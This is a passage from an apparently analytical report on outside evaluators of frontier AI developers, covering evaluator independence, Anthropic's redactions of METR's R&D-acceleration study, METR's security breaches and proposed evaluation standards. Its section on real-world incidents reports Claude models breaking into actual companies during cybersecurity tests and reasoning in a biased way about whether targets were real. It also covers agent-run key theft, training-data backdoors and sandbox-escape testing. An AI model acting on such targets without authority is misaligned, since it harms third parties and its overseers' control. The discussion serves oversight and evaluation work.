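Experts told Reuters that they doubted the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who heads Humane Intelligence, said that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

Anthropic's best reply is that choosing an evaluator is different from controlling it. Once METR's team has staff-level access and can publish without approval, Anthropic cannot stop it from publishing criticism. Anthropic also chose METR after METR had written in May that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, so Anthropic was probably not looking for a lenient evaluator.

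This is a reasonable defence of choosing METR, but it doesn't answer the objection to the system. Anthropic decides which organisations may enter, which tier they belong to, and presumably whether they may stay. Amodei's essay calls the access ongoing, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) calls it permanent in its headline. But the terms Reuters reported include no minimum period and no protection for an evaluator whose findings displease the company. Without these protections, METR could lose its access after publishing one damning report.

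Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators with the bank examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. The examiners' authority comes from the state, and a bank can't remove them. Krell thought the comparison also counted against Anthropic because large banks get rotating teams of examiners who can draw on decades of experience. An outside body that assigned evaluators to developers would make the AI arrangement much more like bank supervision, but Anthropic's plan doesn't include one.

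### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR published its first major findings from deep access to Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the October announcement. They came from a project that Anthropic describes as separate from the embedding. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done between 12 August and 29 October. It examines how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, how much of the change is due to AI, and whether anything is likely to stop the trend. If AI makes AI research much faster, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

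As usual, METR accepted free credits but no payment, and it used the credits mostly to analyse data. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of how much staff used AI, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring research acceleration met METR often, collected data for it and commented on its work. Their help saved METR a great deal of time, but it also meant that the people who knew the evidence best, and could most easily influence how METR interpreted it, worked for the company under review.

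Anthropic still withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out certain subjects by prior agreement.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and said the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one measure of capability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

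The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent improvement look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

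METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, that would mean Anthropic's models would be improving at only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

Employees' estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the older Claude Mythos 5. If this estimate and the lower figure are both roughly right, most of the extra output doesn't turn into better models, perhaps because experiments still need computing power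 and time. People may also be poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help. METR found these self-reports hard to interpret.

Anthropic let METR use results for three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only public models, he writes, a sceptic could have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace.

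METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times as it received more detailed information, and it warned that it might still be missing an important one. An evaluator with less access or less time might have settled on one of METR's earlier views.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact non-public information from the assessment, as it could with METR's review of the August risk report. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

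METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version summarizes the data METR saw instead of describing it in detail, and Mowshowitz says it also omits the analysis of possible obstacles. The redactions also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that the table and its notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what was redacted.

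Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the arguments.

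The safety argument for redaction is serious. If a particular way of using AI doubles the pace of research, describing it publicly could speed up the race further. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell which reason decided a given redaction. METR's embedded team may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR lists narrower rights for the acceleration study, where it could say only whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

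METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. METR's own team disagreed, and the headline estimate is the view of most of the staff who worked on the project. A summary is a poor substitute for evidence this ambiguous, because another expert might have interpreted it differently. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

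Readers still have some reasons to believe the conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so what it saw inside Anthropic apparently changed its mind. METR also published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. It said the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, and it showed Anthropic speeding up while its chief executive was calling for everyone to slow down. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than her colleagues' report. She said the company seemed to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on her reading of the report and the policy.

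It is less clear that publication hurt Anthropic much. KSL reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever. METR's findings would have alarmed some investors, but others would have been pleased to learn that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. The episode doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a report that was bad for both its reputation and its share price.

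A right to publish conclusions may be worth little unless evaluators can also publish the evidence. The assessment gave readers roughly what Amodei had promised in September, key findings without editorial control, but they still couldn't check the most important part of the argument. METR's embedded team should be able to publish more, since Anthropic can redact its reports only in narrow categories. But if those categories include information about training and computing power, Anthropic could redact much the same evidence from the team's reports.

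Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should want to read the full version. A committee that kept the report confidential could question METR's reasoning without publishing details that would help Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic could not refuse a committee as easily as it can refuse an evaluator.

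## What developers need to trust in an evaluator

A developer that gives outside evaluators access to its secrets needs them to be careful as well as honest. An honest evaluator can still let something slip in conversation, have a password stolen, or run a dangerous test in an environment that turns out to be connected to the internet. In 2026 an attacker stole a key from METR, and AI models taking tests built by Irregular broke into real companies.

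### How METR keeps secrets

In February 2026, METR described how its staff apply the six levels of its confidentiality policy. They put the level at the start of document titles and chat channel names, so nobody has to remember it. They call an unreleased model by its codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can send it prompts or see its answers.

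METR says these rules mainly prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems, but they also limit how much a disloyal employee could reveal. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about meeting titles that appear on screens outside rooms, and about betting on prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. Even a denial can reveal information, because if staff deny having access to one company's new model but won't comment on another's, a listener can guess that they have access to the second.

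The policy also limits what staff say about developers. They may rely only on public information, and METR asks them not to make sweeping claims outside official statements, such as that no developer has a model close to managing a certain task. This is sensible because listeners would assume the speaker had seen unreleased models. But it means some of the people who know most about the developers can say less about them in public than a well-read outsider can.

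### METR's two security incidents

The theft of about $600,000 in free credits began in March, a month after METR described these precautions. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, which held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had used AI to write the web page that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the page silently disabled its login. The attacker found the page and got the key by asking an agent for it. METR's internal barriers limited the damage because the researcher had no access to confidential information or unreleased models.

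In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. While it investigated, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data.

Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database should have held only results from public models, but METR had mistakenly included some output from sensitive ones. METR took the faulty service down during the first alarm, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed the same service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

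METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. The May incident should still worry developers more, because that time the barrier around confidential material failed. METR already had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls on a particular date. It doesn't show that staff follow those controls over time.

METR has since tightened its rules about keeping keys on personal machines, and it reviews the security of researchers' applications before they go online. It moved its public services to a separate environment so that a mistake there can't expose internal data. It also hired a head of security.

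There is no public evidence that disclosing the incidents increased or reduced trust in METR. The trade press reported them without much drama, although the headline of ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* stressed that nobody had noticed for weeks. Developers kept working with METR, which published its test of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the disclosure. Anthropic gave six METR employees staff-level access in October.

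But these decisions are weak evidence of the disclosure's effect. METR had alerted the company that supplied the credits when it discovered the theft, and it showed several developers its account before publishing it. The developers may have valued METR's candour, or they may have had nobody else to turn to. METR also could not have counted on keeping either incident secret, because the company knew about the theft and the security researcher knew about the database.

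### When a test reaches the real world

Cybersecurity evaluations carry an extra risk because the evaluator asks the model to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three of Claude's four break-ins at real organisations, which happened during tests in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

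Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything. The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, dated from January, so both the developer and the evaluator had missed it for about seven months.

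Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It said that both companies could have examined the records more thoroughly, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It later admitted that when it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy that spring, the effort had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

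Irregular's public account covers only one of the cases, in which a test's made-up target had the same name as a real website. The Record reports that Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the match. Irregular also pointed out that someone can register a matching web address after an evaluator has designed a test.

Other developers had similar trouble. Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation. OpenAI described another case with the same combination of an open connection and a matching name (quoted in Willison, 2026). Because there are few established evaluators, one evaluator's mistakes can affect several developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* called for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during tests.

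Anthropic came to see more of the fault as its own. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, after a fuller analysis, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. Only Anthropic could have trained the models differently, although Irregular could have sealed the test environment.

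Irregular had helped Anthropic with the first review, although neither company could judge its own share of the blame impartially. Anthropic then signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks to investigate, which the two sides could extend. The agreement also let employees share confidential information with the investigators.

### The conditions for starting again

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. The pause wasn't limited to Irregular, so other evaluators lost access because of a mistake they hadn't made. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that both kinds of testing had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic had asked every organisation testing unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to the following practices:

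- **Isolation.** The test environment has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- **A trial run.** The model first tries to escape from the environment under close human supervision. The evaluator also confirms that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task may look for another way to complete it.
- **Clear limits.** The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of assuring it that there is no connection.
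- **Live monitoring.** An automated monitor watches each run, ends it if the model goes out of bounds, and alerts a person.

Anthropic said it follows the same practices internally. By September it was describing them as requirements for partners. An evaluator that ignored them would presumably lose its access, so Anthropic can enforce them without going to court.

Some tests need internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions. When a test needs this access, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. This is reasonable after what happened, but it also gives the developer a say in which tests take place. A less scrupulous developer could cite safety to avoid a test it expected to be embarrassing.

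### What deeper access reveals and what it puts at risk

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access, AL1 to AL3. Four months later, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopted the same labels for a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. But the two schemes differ in what they include:

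| Level | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and raw chain of thought; versions without safeguards; basic information about training and tests; at least 20 working days | The model's answers; basic documentation |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each word; detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests; at least 20 working days | Also the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and a partial view of the model's internal activity |
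| AL3 | Also a full view of internal activity; full reports of the developer's own tests; details of the training data; more than 20 working days | Full access to the weights, the design, the training data and the internal activity |

A contract that promised "AL1" would therefore include the raw chain of thought under one scheme but not the other. Hurel and colleagues want the field to settle on common terms, and it needs them to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

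An evaluator with only AL1 access would probably miss a backdoor. Suppose somebody has tampered with a model's training data so that the model writes sabotaged code whenever a request contains a particular three-word phrase. If each word could be any of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases, and an evaluator who tried a million of them would have a one in a million chance of finding the right one. Reading the chain of thought probably wouldn't help, because nothing would lead the model to mention the phrase until a request contained it.

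With AL3 access, the evaluator could calculate how small changes to a request affect the activity inside the model, and use this to guide a search for requests that push the model towards sabotage. The search might still fail, but the evaluator would no longer have to guess which requests to try. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors are very hard to find with black-box access, even if the evaluator has all the training data. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a model whose developer kept the weights private.

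Developers hesitate because the access that helps an evaluator find a backdoor could also help a thief copy the model, or a saboteur install a backdoor. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts to match each kind of access with its dangers, and then suggested safeguards for most of the dangers. Some of their main pairings are:

| What the evaluator can reach | Main danger, with its rating | Suggested safeguards |
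|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Learning to bypass its safety controls (high); copying its abilities by training another model on its answers (medium) | Time limits; agreed rules for reporting flaws; logs of each session |
| The model's internals, to read | Theft of the weights (high) | Secure computing environments that block exports; staff screening |
| The model's internals, to change | Tampering, including backdoors (high) | None listed for tampering itself; isolated fine-tuning is the closest |
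| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods (high) | Access only to what the task requires; non-compete clauses |
| Results of the developer's tests | Accidental exposure (high) | Security training; a duty to report incidents |

Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how seriously people take these dangers. But Hurel and colleagues argue for managing the risks of access rather than refusing access. They call their ratings indicative, and none of their real-world examples involves an evaluator deliberately stealing from a developer. The closest is Meta's 2023 release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, after which the full weights appeared on a file-sharing network.

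According to Hurel and colleagues, stolen logins and access that nobody cancelled make every other danger worse. METR's stolen key and misplaced data look more like these ordinary security failures than a plot to steal a model. Hardware security keys, logins that expire automatically and prompt reporting of breaches would address much of the problem without affecting what an evaluator can investigate or say.

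Developers can also give evaluators deeper access without handing over the weights, by letting them send requests to the developer's servers or work on its premises. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 safely. Anthropic has said that deeper access made government testers more effective.

### Safeguards that weaken independence

Other safeguards let the developer watch the evaluator or decide what it may see. Escorts are routine in other industries, and OpenAI used them when METR and Redwood tested its monitoring. But an employee may not mention a failed test while a colleague from security is listening. An escort can also tell the company what the evaluators seem to suspect, which gives it time to prepare answers. Developers could reduce this problem by having escorts watch the equipment but stay out of interviews.

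A developer can use logs to catch an evaluator who is copying its model, but the logs also contain the evaluator's test questions, which the developer could use in training. A security team could keep the logs and open them only if it suspected misuse, without showing them to the people who train the model.

Hurel and colleagues would limit evaluators to what they need to know and make the developer alone responsible for approving access on this basis. This could hinder an evaluation, because an evaluator may not know which document it needs until it has seen another. Requiring a security assessment before access is reasonable, but a developer could set the standard so high that only its preferred evaluators passed. An outside body could do the assessment instead, and several developers could accept the result.

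Barring evaluators from working for rival developers is probably the most damaging of these safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and developers and evaluators were discussing such a bar for embedded staff in October. If it applied to whole organisations, an evaluator that had worked equally with four developers would have to choose one. If that developer then shut it out, it would lose all its access instead of a quarter, so it would have much more reason to soften its reports. Barring only the individuals who have seen a developer's secrets, and separating them from their colleagues as METR does with its team at Anthropic, would protect the secrets without making the whole organisation depend on one company.

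## Standards that evaluators and developers have proposed

Evaluators have mostly negotiated with developers privately and one at a time. Since 2025, both sides have also published general standards they think evaluations should meet. These standards are voluntary, and an evaluator could not sue a developer merely for ignoring them. They may still lead developers to keep more of their promises, because outsiders can compare an arrangement with a published minimum.

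A public standard makes outsiders more likely to recognise a breach. For example, AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators, gave readers a way to judge the four days that SecureBio had to test OpenAI's Astra. In the earlier calculation that included reputation, outsiders had a 0.5 chance of hearing about a breach, and the limit on temptation was 45. If a standard raised that chance to 0.8, the limit would rise to about 61.

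A shared standard also helps evaluators negotiate. An evaluator that insists on the right to publish may lose the work to a less demanding rival, but if all the established evaluators insist on it, the developer has few alternatives. Even so, each evaluator can still win access by quietly accepting weaker terms, and developers may treat the minimum as all they need to offer.

### Who wrote the terms

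AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that includes SecureBio and Transluce. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's public launch in San Diego, promised the release of a new standard. METR staff also contributed, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The evaluators who wrote the standard accept duties under it, but they also benefit, because it calls for developers to give better access and defines a good evaluator as one that works much as they do.

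SecureBio helped write AEF-1, has adopted it, and explains publicly how it applies each part. It has also added its own rules to protect its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's results on the private and shared tasks, which could reveal that a developer had trained on the shared ones. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't work on particular questions. SecureBio's contracts forbid training on its tests, but it designed these precautions to prevent harmful misuse even if a developer breaks the contract.

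The AI Evaluator Forum published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to host evaluators at Anthropic. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed it. They want every frontier company to embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and to let those organisations say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

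METR proposed its own terms in October. It wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. These terms would give METR better access, though not fees.

Developers have also published their own terms. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that members follow or have considered, "rather than prescribed standards". The members benefit if regulators and the public accept these practices as adequate. OpenAI published its own principles in September 2026, when it was under pressure to match Anthropic's promise.

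The main terms compare as follows. The AEF-1 row describes the standard as SecureBio applies it.

| Text | Access | Independence | Publication | Disclosure of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Models close to the release version; evaluator asks for versions without safeguards | No developer control; no payment that depends on results; funding disclosed | Evaluator controls the analysis and writing; developer can identify confidential business information | Evaluator says if access was insufficient and whether redactions affect the conclusions |
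| Open letter | Training, deployment, oversight, safeguards and serious incidents | No ownership or governance by developers; no "other significant commercial business" with them; no payment that depends on findings | "Full editorial control" | Methods, findings, access and the broader terms |
| METR's October terms | Ideally close to that of an employee doing similar research; private interviews | METR's general policy is to take no payment and disclose conflicts it can't remove | Timely | Limits on access, and redactions |
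| Frontier Model Forum | "Only the minimum information necessary" | "Independence of judgment"; no rules on money or shares | Ways of sharing findings left to future work | Assessors should be open about limitations |
| OpenAI's September principles | Agreed before testing | Conflicts disclosed | Assessors control their findings; developer can protect sensitive information | Methods disclosed |

The texts differ most on how much access evaluators should get. The Frontier Model Forum's members start from what a particular test requires, while METR starts from what an employee could see.

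The Frontier Model Forum also counts some work that doesn't check the developer's claims as third-party assessment. For example, an outside biologist who designs tests for a company's internal use is a third-party assessor. The report allows the developer's own staff to carry out some of the open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent. A company could therefore follow much of the report without letting an outsider question its own conclusions.

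But the report also describes a useful check in which an outside assessor reruns some of the developer's tests, similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The assessor focuses on results that are surprising, important to safety or close to a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says these reruns often reveal subtle errors, but acknowledges that assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original test, which are often hard to get.

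Evaluators and developers agree less about publication than their stated standards suggest. OpenAI and the letter's signatories both want evaluators to control their findings, but OpenAI makes a broad exception for sensitive information. SecureBio says developers have no authority to redact results to hide unfavourable findings. This is a good rule, but a developer that wants to hide a bad result can usually give another reason. Anthropic said it made cuts to METR's acceleration study to avoid helping other developers move faster, so a ban on hiding unfavourable findings would not have prevented the cuts.

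Editorial control can also be partial. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Readers couldn't see which words were Anthropic's.

### Conflicts of interest that the standards allow

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum is too close to the industry and traces the links among its twelve member organisations. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. One of METR's board members was a founding adviser to Transluce. These links suggest that the twelve members' opinions are not all independent of one another, though they don't show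 that any finding was biased.

A follow-up about AEF-1 itself is more damaging. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has been asked to invest in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During an evaluation of the company, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman uses the story to illustrate these alleged gaps in AEF-1:

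- Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- It requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns them, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to control them.
- It is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
- It allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation.

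New wording could close most of these gaps. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Evaluators can't close the last gap by promising to behave well, because only the developer, or somebody with power over it, can guarantee that an evaluator will keep its access after a harsh report.

Accountants already work under stricter conflict-of-interest rules than AI evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic by that standard. A field with a few hundred specialists would lose many of its best evaluators if it adopted accountants' rules immediately, but it could apply them to the people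 who lead an assessment sooner than to everyone who helps.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator can be independent and still have to take most of what it hears on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor can do | State of practice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
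| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted about the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looks like AAL-1 because METR accepted OpenAI's answers about training without verifying them. METR's report on four companies and its study of Anthropic's research are closer to AAL-2. METR saw internal data for both, but a company determined to deceive it could probably have succeeded.

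A pilot by AVERI and Google shows what the higher levels might involve. An evaluator that tests a private model through an API normally has to send its questions to the developer in readable form. In August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the two sides protected their secrets with pre-approved redactions to the code and with hardware attestation, in which a chip cryptographically proves what software it is running. The pilot left some things unverified and AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process, so it did more to protect AVERI's questions from Google than to rule out deception by Google.

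Assurance levels also assume that there is a clear claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that there usually is. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to seize control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but they may simply have trained their models to do well on those tests. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and that the field can't develop standards while it relies on judgements whose evidence is hidden.

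Apollo Research would start by getting developers to state their claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and publish the results. Apollo calls these principles a minimal starting point. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI agreed to an assessment along these lines, with a team of six working inside the company for four months. According to Mowshowitz, the team will test four claims:

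- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

This doesn't solve Cotra's problem, because Apollo may find that no available test can settle a claim. Reporting this would still be useful, since readers would learn that the developer was relying on a claim nobody could show to be true. Labeling an audit AAL-2 would be much less useful if the claim it checked was too vague to be false.

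### Pressure from insurers and customers

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, because they don't expect developers to accept deeper audits out of goodwill. They also want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover for those risks.

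If ordinary insurance policies clearly excluded AI risks, a developer that wanted cover for them would have to buy it separately, and the insurer could insist on an audit first. An insurer can refuse cover or charge more after a bad report, and it may be able to refuse a claim if the developer lied to get the policy. A government customer can make an audit a condition of its contract and stop buying if the developer refuses one. Insurers and government customers can enforce their contracts in court, and they don't need the developer's permission to test its next model.

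Commercial pressure from insurers and customers would probably work best against common, measurable harms, such as faulty code or leaked customer data. An insurer can price these from past claims, but it has no such record for loss of control over an AI system, and the damage could exceed what it could pay. Customers may also care more about whether a product works for them than about what the developer's unreleased models do. METR's reviews mostly concern risks such as loss of control, for which commercial pressure is weakest.

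Some of the paper's authors would benefit if its advice were followed. Two worked for the AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that donates to AVERI. Others worked at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could expect more work, and at UL Solutions, a product testing company. Being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim, but these interests are a reason to look closely at the recommendations.

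### What happens when practice falls short

SecureBio has publicly adopted AEF-1, but no outside body appears to check whether it or any other adopter complies. SecureBio describes its own compliance and promises to keep a dated record of changes to its practices. No frontier developer appears to have committed to AEF-1, so the standard mainly binds evaluators, who have the least power to provide the access it calls for.

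SecureBio says it controls the analysis and writing of its public reports and publishes its own report where disclosure is appropriate. But UA.News reports that it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its current review. SecureBio may see no contradiction, since it can control what a report says even if Anthropic controls whether it is published. It may also treat a review of Anthropic's risk report differently from a test of a model. Still, either the standard lets a developer block publication, in which case it protects very little, or it forbids this and SecureBio, which helped write it, has accepted an exception.

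Anthropic's deal with Accenture seems to breach the letter of the signatories' standard more plainly. The signatories said evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier companies, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could meet that standard and still fail the signatories'. Anthropic never agreed to the signatories' standard, so the only consequence was that journalists could point out the difference.

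METR's published proposal helped readers assess the agreements OpenAI signed with evaluators in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compared them with METR's wish for access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including training code. OpenAI would choose which employees Apollo could speak to, and Transluce could use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article drew these facts largely from the announcements of the agreements.

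OpenAI could also choose which promise to be judged by. Mowshowitz notes that it presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible, but didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge of employee-like access. When several standards exist, a developer can meet the weakest one and truthfully say that it has kept its word.

Some terms are hard to enforce even if the developer accepts them. METR wants private interviews with employees, for example, but an evaluator can't learn much from someone who fears losing their job. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.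 A useful standard would have to protect employees who speak to evaluators, as well as the evaluators themselves.

### Whether voluntary standards lead to law

One argument for voluntary standards is that they give legislators something to copy. A rule that requires "appropriate access" means little until evaluators and developers know what access a serious assessment needs. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers start hosting embedded assessments now, with continuous work and detailed public reports at least every quarter. A year of this would show whether quarterly reports are practical and which secrets need protection.

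Voluntary proposals in this field have spread before. METR developed an early method for increasing safeguards as models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. Governments are also writing guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which treats outside evaluators as crucial to trust in AI. Courts can give a voluntary standard some force without new legislation, because they sometimes treat an industry's published practices as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

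The opposing argument is that voluntary arrangements make law look unnecessary. Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic is so implausible that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave companies alone. CNBC's report quotes no official who cited the evaluators as a reason. It attributes Trump's attitude to his unwillingness to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market, so he might well have resisted regulation even without voluntary standards.

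The evidence doesn't settle whether voluntary standards delay legislation, but some seem much more likely to do so than others. Legislators learn little about what is missing when developers present their existing habits as best practice, but they can see which terms they would have to impose when evaluators publish what they asked for and what the developer refused.

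## Government testers and the move from voluntary agreements to law

Governments began much as METR did, by asking developers for access to their models. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised the British government early access for safety research. Tech Monitor's *White House secures AI safety commitment* reports that the promise came alongside a new £100 million taskforce chaired by the investor Ian Hogarth. The taskforce became what is now the UK's AI Security Institute.

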